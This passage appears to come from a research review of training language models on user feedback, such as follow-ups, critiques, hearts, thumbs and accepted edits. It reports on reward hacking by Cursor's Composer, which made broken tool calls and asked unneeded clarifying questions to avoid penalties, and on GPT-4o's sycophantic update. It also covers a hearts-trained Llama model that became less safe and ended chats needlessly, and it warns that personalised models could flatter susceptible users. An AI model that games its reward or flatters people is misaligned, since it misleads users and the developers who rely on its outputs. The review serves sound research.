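Applying Bayes' rule also gives complaints the opposite effect to the one in the worked example. Suppose the model gives the bare "YES" and the full sentence equally often, and users complain after 40% of the full sentences but only 1% of the bare answers. By Bayes' rule, a complaint raises the probability that the model gave the full sentence from 50% to 98%. This gives the full sentence an advantage of +0.67, so training would reinforce the answer that drew the complaint. SDPO avoids this because its prompt tells the model to be guided by the follow-up, not to guess which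 answer the user received. Kleine Buening and colleagues call their assumptions highly stylised and present the result as intuition, so the evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

### Results on real conversations

The main experiment used feedback from real users. The researchers trained four models on the 14,000 of WildFeedback's roughly 20,000 conversations that had follow-ups, about 50,000 follow-ups in all. The theory requires each model to reread its own answers, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers in these conversations. The table shows scores before and after training. AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and Arena-Hard's hard prompts are mostly maths and coding.

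| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| Olmo3-7B, before DPO | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 |

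Every model improved on AlpacaEval and IFEval, though most of the gains were small. NVIDIA's AlpacaEval scores had standard errors of about 1.7 points, so Qwen3-8B's gain of 2.6 points would be weak evidence on its own. Qwen3-4B gained the most on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on the hard prompts. The researchers suggest that this is because smaller models interpret follow-ups less reliably. Alternatively, the model may have learned to assume wishes that users hadn't stated, as Liu and colleagues suspected their model had.

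Training Qwen3-4B to copy the answers in WildFeedback lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so imitating the old answers does not explain the gains. But SDPO can also push a model away from the logged answers, and moving away from GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers may improve the model whether or not users complained about them, as with DRIFT. Pairing each answer with a follow-up from a different conversation would show how much the user's words contribute.

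Some indirect evidence suggests that the words of the feedback contribute. Qwen3-8B reached only 50.7 on AlpacaEval when trained on 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, which contain less feedback, and its score on the hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. The paper does not compare SDPO with PPO or DPO on the same conversations, so it does not show whether training on the words works better than training on a preference pair made from them.

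### Adapting to simulated users

A second set of experiments used feedback written by models. Qwen3-8B played a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, and commented briefly on each one. Qwen3-4B trained on these comments as they arrived. After 50 interactions, its summaries beat those of the original model in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200 in over 95%. This matched or slightly exceeded the original model's performance when its prompt described the user's preferences. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, Qwen3-4B soon adapted to them.

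In a longer run, Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated a user who introduced three compatible preferences, 500 interactions apart. The model being trained learned each new preference without losing the earlier ones. This setup approximates personal taste much more closely than Zhang's test of changing preferences, which only required a scorer to favour one dataset over another.

The simulated user was unusually helpful, though. It was told to judge each answer only against the stated preferences and say nothing else, whereas 82% of real follow-ups in the sample behind WildReward were neutral. The same model also served as the judge, and was told to consider style and ignore factual accuracy. The results show that SDPO can learn consistent, clearly expressed preferences very quickly, but not how quickly it would learn from someone who mostly just asks the next question. A method that adapts this fast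 would also adapt to a user trying to steer it towards unsafe behaviour.

### Learning from a second attempt

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines critiques with ordinary rewards. A model attempts a problem, reads a critique and tries again. The training aims to improve its first attempt on future problems, when no critique will be available. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, generated all the critiques used to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

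Their self-distillation method trains the model to give its revised answer on the first attempt. The size of each step depends on how much better the revised answer scored than the average first attempt. Suppose a quarter of first attempts at a puzzle are right and all the revised attempts are. Each revised attempt then has an advantage of 0.75. If the algorithm compared the revised attempts only with one another, as GRPO normally would, each would have an advantage of zero and the model would learn nothing.

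The other method, feedback modelling, adds to normal training by also teaching the model to predict the critique of its own answer. The model can then learn from every failed attempt, even on a problem it has never solved, where a reward of zero each time doesn't show it how to improve.

| Test | GRPO, rewards only | With self-distillation | With feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
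| Shortest-path puzzles | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| WritingBench, out of 10 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains were large on puzzles, where the training and test problems were similar, and modest on mathematics. Practising with critiques alone made the model better at revising but barely improved its first attempts.

Song and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced each critique with one sentence labeling the previous answer correct or incorrect, and kept the self-distillation method the same. Accuracy was lower on both Knights and Knaves and MATH-500, so the content of the critiques helped. But the critiques came from a model nearly 30 times the size of the learner. A critique that identifies a wrong step can pass on some of the larger model's skill at the task, and most chatbot users could not supply that skill.

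### Critiques that train the grader

The methods so far use feedback to improve the policy, but feedback can also improve the reward model, which can then grade any number of new answers. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies this approach for tasks where experts can judge an answer well but have time to judge only a few.

All the feedback in their experiments comes from a strong language model, which stands in for the expert. A weaker model is both the policy and the starting point for the reward model. In one setting, Qwen3-8B writes short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 is the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 plans experiments in AI alignment research and Claude Opus 4.5 is the expert. For each answer, the expert writes a detailed critique, then gives a score out of 100.

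To limit over-optimisation, the researchers train the policy against the weak reward model only until the expert's scores start to fall. The expert then critiques a fresh batch of the policy's answers, and the researchers use those critiques to update the reward model before resuming training. Fresh critiques matter because by then the policy has learned to produce answers that the reward model overrates and that earlier critiques don't cover.

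Ye and Benton tested two ways to update the reward model. The first, which takes fewer resources, changes the model's instructions but not its weights. A strong model compares the expert's critiques with those of the weak reward model and writes a new grading rubric. With this method, the researchers checked the policy for over-optimisation every 50 steps, using 100 expert grades each time. The second method fine-tunes the reward model to write critiques and scores like the expert's. These reward models held up better during training, so the researchers collected new critiques at fixed intervals instead of waiting for the expert's scores to fall.

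They measured success against a policy trained directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 graded answers. This training raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, so a method that recovers 35% of the gap for stories gains about 14 points. The table shows the share of the gap recovered and the reduction in expert judgements.

| Reward model | Stories | Research plans |
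|---|---|---|
| Weak model, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Weak model with new rubrics | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on fewer critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rubrics helped with stories but not with research plans, where the unaided weak model did just as well. Rewriting the rubrics a second or third time brought little further benefit in either setting. Fine-tuning recovered the full gap in both, although the smaller number of critiques it needed was still in the thousands. In the story setting, training on a small number of critiques at first made the reward model agree less with the expert.

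Another test by Ye and Benton shows the value of collecting feedback during training. They used the reward model from each successive round of the story experiment to train a new policy from the beginning. The first-round model, which was trained on critiques of only the untrained policy's stories, did not recover the full gap, but the models from the next two rounds did. This benefit comes from continuing to collect feedback, so it might appear with scores or binary labels too.

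### Scores without critiques

In their most informative control, Ye and Benton trained a reward model in the story setting to predict the expert's score but not the words of the critique, using as many judgements as the largest fine-tuning run. The policy over-optimised against this reward model within 200 steps in every round. Each update restored the reward model's agreement with the expert, but the agreement soon collapsed again. The reward model trained on full critiques was much more robust.

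They also tried the reverse, showing the weak reward model the expert's critique without the score. The model used the critique to write its own assessments, and the researchers trained it on those that did not mention having seen one. This recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as training on critiques and scores together with a similar amount of data, so adding the scores made no measurable difference.

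This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to train on satisfaction scores. The expert judged carefully and used a scale with a hundred levels, but the reward model trained on those scores was easily exploited, so the finer scale was not enough to make the reward robust.

However, the two reward models differ in more than the feedback they were trained on. The one trained on critiques writes an assessment before it gives a score, while the one trained on scores gives a score immediately. Reasoning before grading could account for some of the difference in results, regardless of the training data. The researchers also trained the story policies without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, the reward model trained on scores might have stayed reliable for longer.

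Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and ran the scores-only control in one setting. They did not test binary labels. They also measured savings in judgements rather than hours, and a human expert would need much longer to write a detailed critique than to give a score or choose between two stories.

### Rewarding the right reasons

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the value of words from the value of reasoning. The Alibaba team studied reward models that write a comparison of two answers and then name the better one. Developers usually train such models by reinforcement learning on binary labels, with a reward of 1 for naming the answer people preferred and 0 otherwise.

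With only two options, a model can easily choose the right one for the wrong reason. It might prefer the short egg answer for its "friendly tone" when people preferred it because it was short. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it chose the right answer, judged against critiques that people had written for HelpSteer3. A specialised 7-billion-parameter reward model did so in 44%. Such mismatches were rare in mathematics, where a wrong method seldom leads to the right number.

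The team therefore added a bonus for sound reasons:

| The reward model's output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong choice | 0 |
| Right choice, critique unlike the human one | 1 |
| Right choice, critique making the same main points | 1 + λ |

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. GPT-5-mini compares the two critiques. On 49 critiques that the researchers had checked by hand, its verdicts were right 86% of the time. Without a human critique for comparison, it was right only 49% of the time.

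Human critiques are scarce, and most of the 164,000 preference pairs used in training had none. For those pairs, another model predicted whether the critique deserved the bonus. It learned from the HelpSteer3 examples and kept learning throughout training. For most pairs, then, human critiques affected training only through this model's predictions.

A control with the same data and settings but no bonus scored lower on all seven benchmarks. The paper reports averages of 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without, but the seven scores it lists for the full method average 63.4%, so the improvement is 1.9 points rather than 3.2. Policies trained with the two reward models differed more clearly. On Arena-Hard, four LLM judges preferred the policy trained with the bonus in 52% of comparisons on average and the other policy in 39%, with the rest tied. The policy trained with the bonus also gave shorter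 answers.

This is some of the best evidence that human-written feedback can improve on binary labels, because both reward models reasoned in writing and learned from the same choices. Training on annotators' written reasons had not helped in NVIDIA's earlier test, but Wang and colleagues rewarded the model only for the main points of a human critique, and only when its choice was right. When they also rewarded good critiques attached to wrong choices, the average fell to 62.8%.

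### Remarks about grids and robots

Two studies outside chatbots collected words directly from people and compared them with simpler feedback. In *From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026), 26 participants were asked to teach a software agent a path across a grid dotted with landmarks. The path was hidden from the agent, but participants could see both the path and the agent's attempt. In one condition they wrote comments such as "Go above the clock and then through the toilet", and GPT-4o converted each comment into labels for individual squares. In other conditions, each comment was reduced to one sentiment score for the whole attempt, or participants chose the better of two attempts.

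| Feedback, after four rounds | Agents that learned the exact path |
|---|---|
| One sentiment score per attempt | 0% |
| Choice between two attempts | 0% |
| Remarks, no instructions to participants | 0% |
| Remarks, with instructions | 25.5% |
| True label for every square visited | 25.0% |

The sentiment condition closely resembles a satisfaction score, and the agent could not learn from it which squares were wrong. Detailed remarks worked as well as perfect labels, partly because participants could point to squares the agent had not yet visited.

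Without instructions, however, participants often wrote things GPT-4o could not interpret, such as telling the agent to follow the grey path, which it couldn't see. These remarks were only about as useful as choices between two attempts. Remarks were more useful when participants had a short guide on what to mention. Chatbot users get no such guide, so their follow-ups are probably more like the uninstructed remarks. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also had people critique a simulated robot arm and a Rubik's Cube program. Each learned more from ten remarks than from ten comparisons.

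*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects binary labels on qualities that annotators name in their own words. An annotator watches two videos of a robot moving toast onto a plate, names the qualities that matter, such as hygiene or speed, and says which video is better on each. One robot may have used its gripper on the toast while the other used the spatula but dropped it. If annotators were asked only which attempt was better overall, they would have to weigh one fault against the other, and the label would not record how they did so.

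A single reward model, trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, takes the name of a quality as input and scores the robot on it. The policy receives a target score for each quality, so users can change its priorities without retraining. For the toast task, annotators compared 295 pairs of videos and made 1,477 judgements using 41 quality names. Each judgement took less time than an overall preference, because the annotator watched a pair once and then answered several questions about it.

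On four real-robot tasks, the new method beat the next best by an average of 38 percentage points, with 20 trials per method on each task. Some of that lead could come from having about five times as many labels per pair, so Torne and colleagues added a baseline in simulation that learned from overall preferences but had the same total number of comparisons. On a task of putting objects into containers, the new method succeeded 84% of the time and this baseline 79%, a difference within the margin of error. On another task, the robot had to place a nut quickly on the right-hand peg, but its training data showed fast placements only on the left. The new method completed about 60% more placements in a given time than the baseline, because it had learned speed and position separately and could combine them. All its labels were still binary, which supports the earlier reply to Whitfill and Slocum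 about asking a wider set of questions.

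## What companies found when they trained on user reactions

Unlike most academic researchers, companies that run popular AI products can train a model on users' reactions to its recent answers, then measure how real users respond to the new version. OpenAI and Meta have described training on button clicks and emoji reactions. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has described training on what programmers do with the generated code and, for one system, on what they ask for next.

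### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Four days later, it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

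OpenAI trains these updates by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably amplified the shift, since it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

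Adding a new signal to the reward can change which answer scores higher, as an invented example shows. Suppose a user asks whether to spend their savings on a business that sells soft-boiled eggs by mail. The main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives the frank answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.69 to 0.68. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

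The results of OpenAI's automatic tests before launch looked good, but none of the tests tracked sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares the behaviour of users given the new version with that of users on the old one. People seemed to like the update. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely on thumbs clicks, choices between two answers and usage patterns, so the company used the same kind of click in both training and approving the model. Zhang's experiment had a similar weakness because it used the same scorer for training and testing.

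Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive A/B results, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday, two days after OpenAI completed the release, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

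In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. The programmer Simon Willison had called that post "relatively thin", and in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* he welcomed the fuller account that OpenAI published on 2 May. In that account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B results are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early.

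The news summary *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to overtraining on thumbs ratings. OpenAI's own account is less definite. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI did not report what happened when it trained the model without the ratings. The episode is strong evidence that thumbs ratings can fail to detect sycophancy, but weaker evidence that they caused it.

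A graded satisfaction score would probably not have prevented the problem. If people were happier with flattering answers, a finer scale would have recorded the same preference in more detail. Written feedback might have helped more, because users who complained after the launch specifically mentioned the flattery, which the thumbs clicks had not revealed. But many more people were using the model by then, and those who enjoyed the flattery would presumably have thanked the model. OpenAI's two posts report no test of follow-up messages as a training signal.

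### Meta's reward for "love" reactions

Meta ran a cleaner experiment, in which three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model differed only in the weight given to one reward. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a response to add a heart, which they do for about one message in 1,000. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model, P[Love], to estimate the chance that a response would get a heart.

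The training data contained a million responses, and users had given hearts to a tenth of them. Every response without a heart counted as a negative example, although most users never react, whatever they think of an answer.

The researchers first checked whether P[Love] could predict how users would react to a new model. For each of ten models, they calculated the average P[Love] score on the same 10,000 prompts and compared it with the change in hearts when Meta tested the model on users. The correlation was 0.95. But Meta had not trained any of the ten models to earn hearts, so the result doesn't show that the score stays reliable once a model is trained to increase it.

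For the main experiment, the team combined P[Love] with two reward models trained on annotators' preferences, one for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and one for safety (weight 0.3). Each reward had its own set of prompts. The model generated four answers to each prompt and learned from the one that scored highest. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

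| Result | No weight on P[Love] | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger weight raised the rate of hearts by 28% (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%), and the smaller weight raised it by 9.7% (1% to 19%). These intervals treat every message as independent, but one user can send many messages, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

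The main visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Responses stayed about the same length. The rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The model also learned to say goodbye. People often add a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have a heart. With the larger weight, the model sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it answered each message with a farewell. But this habit probably explains little of the 28% gain. If farewells still received hearts at twice the usual rate, an extra 2% of messages containing "bye" would raise the total by only about 2%.

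Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Pang and colleagues had found the opposite with BlenderBot, which asked more questions when they selected messages likely to get a joyful reply. The results differed because a joyful reply continues the conversation, while a user can give a heart and leave.

Han and colleagues say the gain in hearts is compatible with maintaining helpfulness and safety. That is a fair description of helpfulness at the smaller weight, but hardly at the larger one, where it fell by 16%. Safety scores fell by a similar amount in both versions. P[Love] tended to penalise proper refusals because users rarely give them a heart, and filtering the training data barely reduced this bias. P[Love] was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

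The team chose hearts partly because they were linked to retention, defined as a new user still being active in the second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of first-day responses with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of retention, compared with 5% for thumbs up. But the live experiment raised the share of responses with hearts by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, a change that small would raise the odds of retention by about 0.02%. Retention is also an uncertain measure of benefit, since a lonely person may return every day to a chatbot that doesn't help them.

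The experiment shows that adding a binary signal from users can change a deployed model's behaviour, even when almost no users provide it. It does not compare binary with natural-language feedback. Han and colleagues list the sentiment of the user's next message as another possible signal, but they did not test it.

### Learning from what programmers accept

A programmer can run the code an AI has written, so their reaction can reflect whether the code works as well as whether the answer sounded good. Cursor has used such reactions to train two kinds of model. It published its evidence in blog posts that also promote the product, and most of the posts give percentage changes without margins of error.

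The first is Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit as they type and handles over 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how Cursor trains it on whether users accept its suggestions. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

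0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by suggesting an edit only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can then suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

Cursor trained Tab with a policy gradient method, the family that includes PPO. The method needs reactions to the current model's own suggestions, so the company released a new version to users and collected their reactions every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions must have stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01). If users had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and the number of unwanted suggestions would fall from 70 to 49. A binary label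 was enough because Tab only had to learn when not to make a suggestion.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current model, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the reactions concern the version being trained. Using older data would increase the risk of over-optimisation.

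In an A/B test, code edits by the updated Composer 1.5 were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's project, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3%. The first two gains were small, and a faster agent may have annoyed people less even if its code was no better.

Composer also learned two ways to exploit its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor changed the reward again because this behavior would have sharply reduced the number of edits. Tab's reward also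 gives zero for doing nothing, but Cursor wanted Tab to hold back.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users notice when the agent fails to help. This is plausible for broken tool calls, but less convincing for faults that users don't notice or even enjoy. A programmer may keep code for months without knowing that it has a security flaw, and the first reactions to the GPT-4o update showed that users can like a fault.

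### Dissatisfied follow-ups as a measure

Since at least November 2025, Cursor has used programmers' follow-up messages to compare versions of its product. In *Improving agent with semantic search*, Heule, Jia and Jain removed a search tool from some users' agents and found 2.2% more dissatisfied follow-ups. Jackson and colleagues also report dissatisfied follow-ups among the results of their A/B test, but they don't say whether the messages were also part of Composer's reward.

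In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe using a language model to assess, from the user's response to the agent's work, whether the user was satisfied. Moving on to the next feature is a strong sign of success, while pasting in a stack trace, the report a program produces when it crashes, is a reliable sign of failure.

Researchers working with recorded conversations were more cautious than Cursor. They usually treated a move to the next request as neutral and an error message without comment as impossible to judge. Cursor's interpretation of these reactions may still be right for its own users, because programmers often run the code before they write again. But Cursor's posts include no figures on how often the language model's judgments match what the programmers thought.

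Cursor checks the verdicts against other evidence, including how much of the agent's code remains in the project after fixed periods. Jain says in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the company looks for several measures to move together instead of optimising one. Comparing measures can reveal output that passes an automatic grader but that developers dislike.

In July 2026, Cursor used the satisfaction verdicts to train Cursor Router, which picks the language model for each request. It trained the router on more than 600,000 live requests, with user satisfaction as the reward. One part of the router, called Compass, predicts whether the user will be satisfied with the response and gives each request a score between 0 and 1. The router sends requests that look easy to a cheap model and harder ones to more expensive models.

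O'Keefe and Volkov report in *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task* that users responded positively to 96% of the requests that Compass rated most likely to succeed and 71% of those it rated least likely. The score clearly helps predict users' reactions, although most users seemed satisfied even in the lowest-rated group.

In A/B tests, the router's highest-quality setting raised satisfaction by about 15% over Claude Opus 4.8 at nearly the same cost. This is the closest any of the companies came to a success with satisfaction scores inferred from follow-ups, but the verdicts used to train the router were also used to measure its success. The router only chooses between finished models, so it cannot teach a model to flatter, though it could learn to favour one that already does.

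Other developers use similar signals. LiteLLM, which also routes requests between models, treats "perfect, that worked. thanks!" as a sign of satisfaction and adjusts its choices. Since users in the recorded conversations seldom thanked the chatbot, such a system may learn slowly unless it also counts complaints. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) starts from users' direct ratings, trains a model to predict satisfaction, and combines the predictions with the ratings to compare coding agents. By asking some users directly, companies could check what they infer from everyone else.

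### Written hints in a commercial model

Cursor has also trained a released model on written feedback, but the company provided the feedback instead of users. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls during one task, so a single mistake hardly affects the reward for the whole attempt. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, the developers inserted a short hint at the point where the agent went wrong. If the agent had called a tool that didn't exist, for example, the hint listed the available tools. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, training then adjusted the model for that turn only. The method is nearly the same as SDPO, but it uses the hint in place of a user's follow-up.

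Cursor applied the method to tool errors, coding style and communication, alongside ordinary rewards for the whole task. The company considered written feedback useful enough to use in training a commercial model, but it did not publish a comparison with and without the hints. The hints were much more reliable than users' messages because developers wrote them to describe a particular improvement.

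### What users agree to

The terms on which a company can access user data affect whose reactions it learns from. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company does not train on data from users who turn on Privacy Mode. If the setting is off, Cursor may use a user's prompts, code and actions in the editor to train its models. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, found this wording still in force on 9 September 2026.

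Those interactions can also serve as ordinary training text. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that Cursor and Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI trained the model on data that included trillions of Cursor tokens showing how developers work with code and AI agents. Someone who leaves Privacy Mode off may therefore contribute much more than their reactions to answers.

New users choose the setting when they create an account, but they may not give it much thought. Martisiute (2026) mentions in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide* having allowed training by accident. Other makers of programming tools describe their terms as opt-in. In its *Product Data Collection and Usage Notice* (2026), JetBrains promises to ask for data clearly and to let users withdraw consent at any time. Zed, another code editor, rules out training on customers' data unless they explicitly agree.

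Cursor turns Privacy Mode on by default for everyone on a team account, and says it respected privacy settings when it built the training data for its router. If it did, most of that data probably comes from people with individual accounts, who may work on smaller projects and judge code differently from professional teams. Cursor sells the router to teams and enterprises, but the router may have learned mostly what satisfies individual users.

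## Risks of a reward fitted to the individual user

OpenAI, Meta and Cursor pooled the reactions of many users to train shared models. A personalised reward depends on the user as well as the answer, so the same answer can score high for one user and low for another.

The best argument for personalising is that an averaged reward fails people whose needs differ from the majority's, such as the poorer students in the Pell Grant example. In *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) tested a starker case, in which half of the simulated users preferred to talk about cats and half about dogs. A single reward model predicted their choices correctly 44% of the time, no better than guessing. A reward that takes the user into account can serve both groups, but it can also train a model to exploit whatever makes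 a particular person easy to please.

### Fitting a model to one user

Nam and colleagues call their method Preference Learning Using Summarization, or PLUS. One language model writes a short summary of a user's past conversations, and the reward model reads the summary along with the prompt and the answer. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes

P(this user prefers A to B) = σ(r(A, summary) − r(B, summary))

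The two models train in turns. The reward model trains with the ordinary loss on the user's past choices. The summariser trains with PPO, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the answer the user chose. If the summary "asks about cooking" leaves that probability at 50%, the reward is −0.69. If "wants short answers" raises it to 80%, the reward is −0.22. The summariser therefore learns to write summaries that help predict the user's choices, regardless of why the user made them.

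| Percentage of choices predicted correctly | One reward for everyone | PLUS | Reward model told the true preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats or dogs | 44.2 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Helpfulness or honesty | 58.1 | 69.4 | 69.1 |
| Any mix of four qualities | 53.5 | 62.1 | 70.6 |
| Real people | 59.8 | 62.9 | – |

Simulated users made the choices in the first three rows. The last row uses PRISM, a collection of conversations with people in 75 countries. The models learned from five of each person's conversations and predicted their choices in a sixth. Personalising gained only about 3 points on PRISM, and PLUS and the other personalised methods did poorly on people who were not in the training data. Real tastes probably vary more from topic to topic than the simulated ones did.

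The summaries were more useful in another test, which added them to GPT-4o's prompt. For 308 new PRISM users, the personalised responses beat GPT-4o's usual ones 72% of the time, as judged by a reward model trained on the users' survey answers rather than by the users themselves. Meta's RLHI similarly puts a persona in the prompt.

*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts the model without a summary or a reward model. As a language model writes, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. UPSHIFT records the activations for the model's first answer in a conversation and for its answer after the user's feedback, then calculates the difference between them. It averages these differences across conversations. If there were only two numbers, and three conversations gave differences of (2, 1), (2, −3) and (2, 2), the average would be (2, 0). The change that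 recurs in every conversation remains, while the changes specific to each topic cancel out. UPSHIFT adds a multiple of this average to the activations whenever the model answers the same user again.

The researchers tested UPSHIFT on 40 simulated users built from LinkedIn profiles, each of whom had 60 four-round conversations with the model. Another language model, which could see each user's profile, then judged answers on new topics. The best version raised Qwen3-8B's Elo rating from 1364 to 1605, a gap that corresponds to winning about 80% of direct comparisons.

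Much of this gain may have little to do with the individual. In a check on five users, each user's own direction scored 32 to 105 Elo points above other users' directions, which corresponds to winning only 55% to 65% of comparisons. The simulated users may have been too alike, since a LinkedIn profile describes a person's career, not their taste in answers. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem when a reward model scored answers on behalf of 1,000 described personas. For nearly 90% of prompts, most of the personas favoured the same answer out of eight.

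### Too few remarks to trust

A typical user says little about their tastes, and each remark is noisy. Suppose users differ in how much they prefer short answers, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around the average, and each remark measures one user's preference with an error of standard deviation 1. The most accurate estimate blends the user's own average with everyone's, a technique called shrinkage. After n remarks,

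weight on the user's own average = 0.5² / (0.5² + 1²/n)

| Remarks | Weight on the user's own average | Squared error, own average only | Squared error, everyone's average only | Squared error, blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Suppose the average user prefers short answers by 0.3, and one user's first four remarks suggest a value of −0.9, a preference for long ones. Blending the two gives an estimate of −0.3. If the user's remarks still average −0.9 after 20, the estimate moves to −0.7. With fewer than four remarks, a developer who relied entirely on them would do worse than one who ignored them.

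Training makes the problem worse because it pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest. If a user has exactly average taste in 20 respects, such as headings, jokes and length, and has made four remarks about each, the highest of the 20 averages will be about 0.9 above the truth by chance alone. Shrinkage would halve this error, but training on the raw averages would push the policy toward a preference the user doesn't have, which is over-optimisation against a single person.

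Shrinkage does not correct systematic errors, such as those caused by a user who says thanks out of habit. The formula also assumes that a user's tastes stay the same, which may not be true of someone who talks to the same chatbot every day.

### Targeting the most susceptible users

Suppose a flattering answer gains one point of feedback from 2% of users and loses one point from everyone else. A model that treats all users alike would lose an average of 0.96 points per user by flattering them, so the majority's disapproval would discourage flattery. Personalisation removes that restraint, because a model that can recognise the 2% gains points by flattering only them and loses none from other users.

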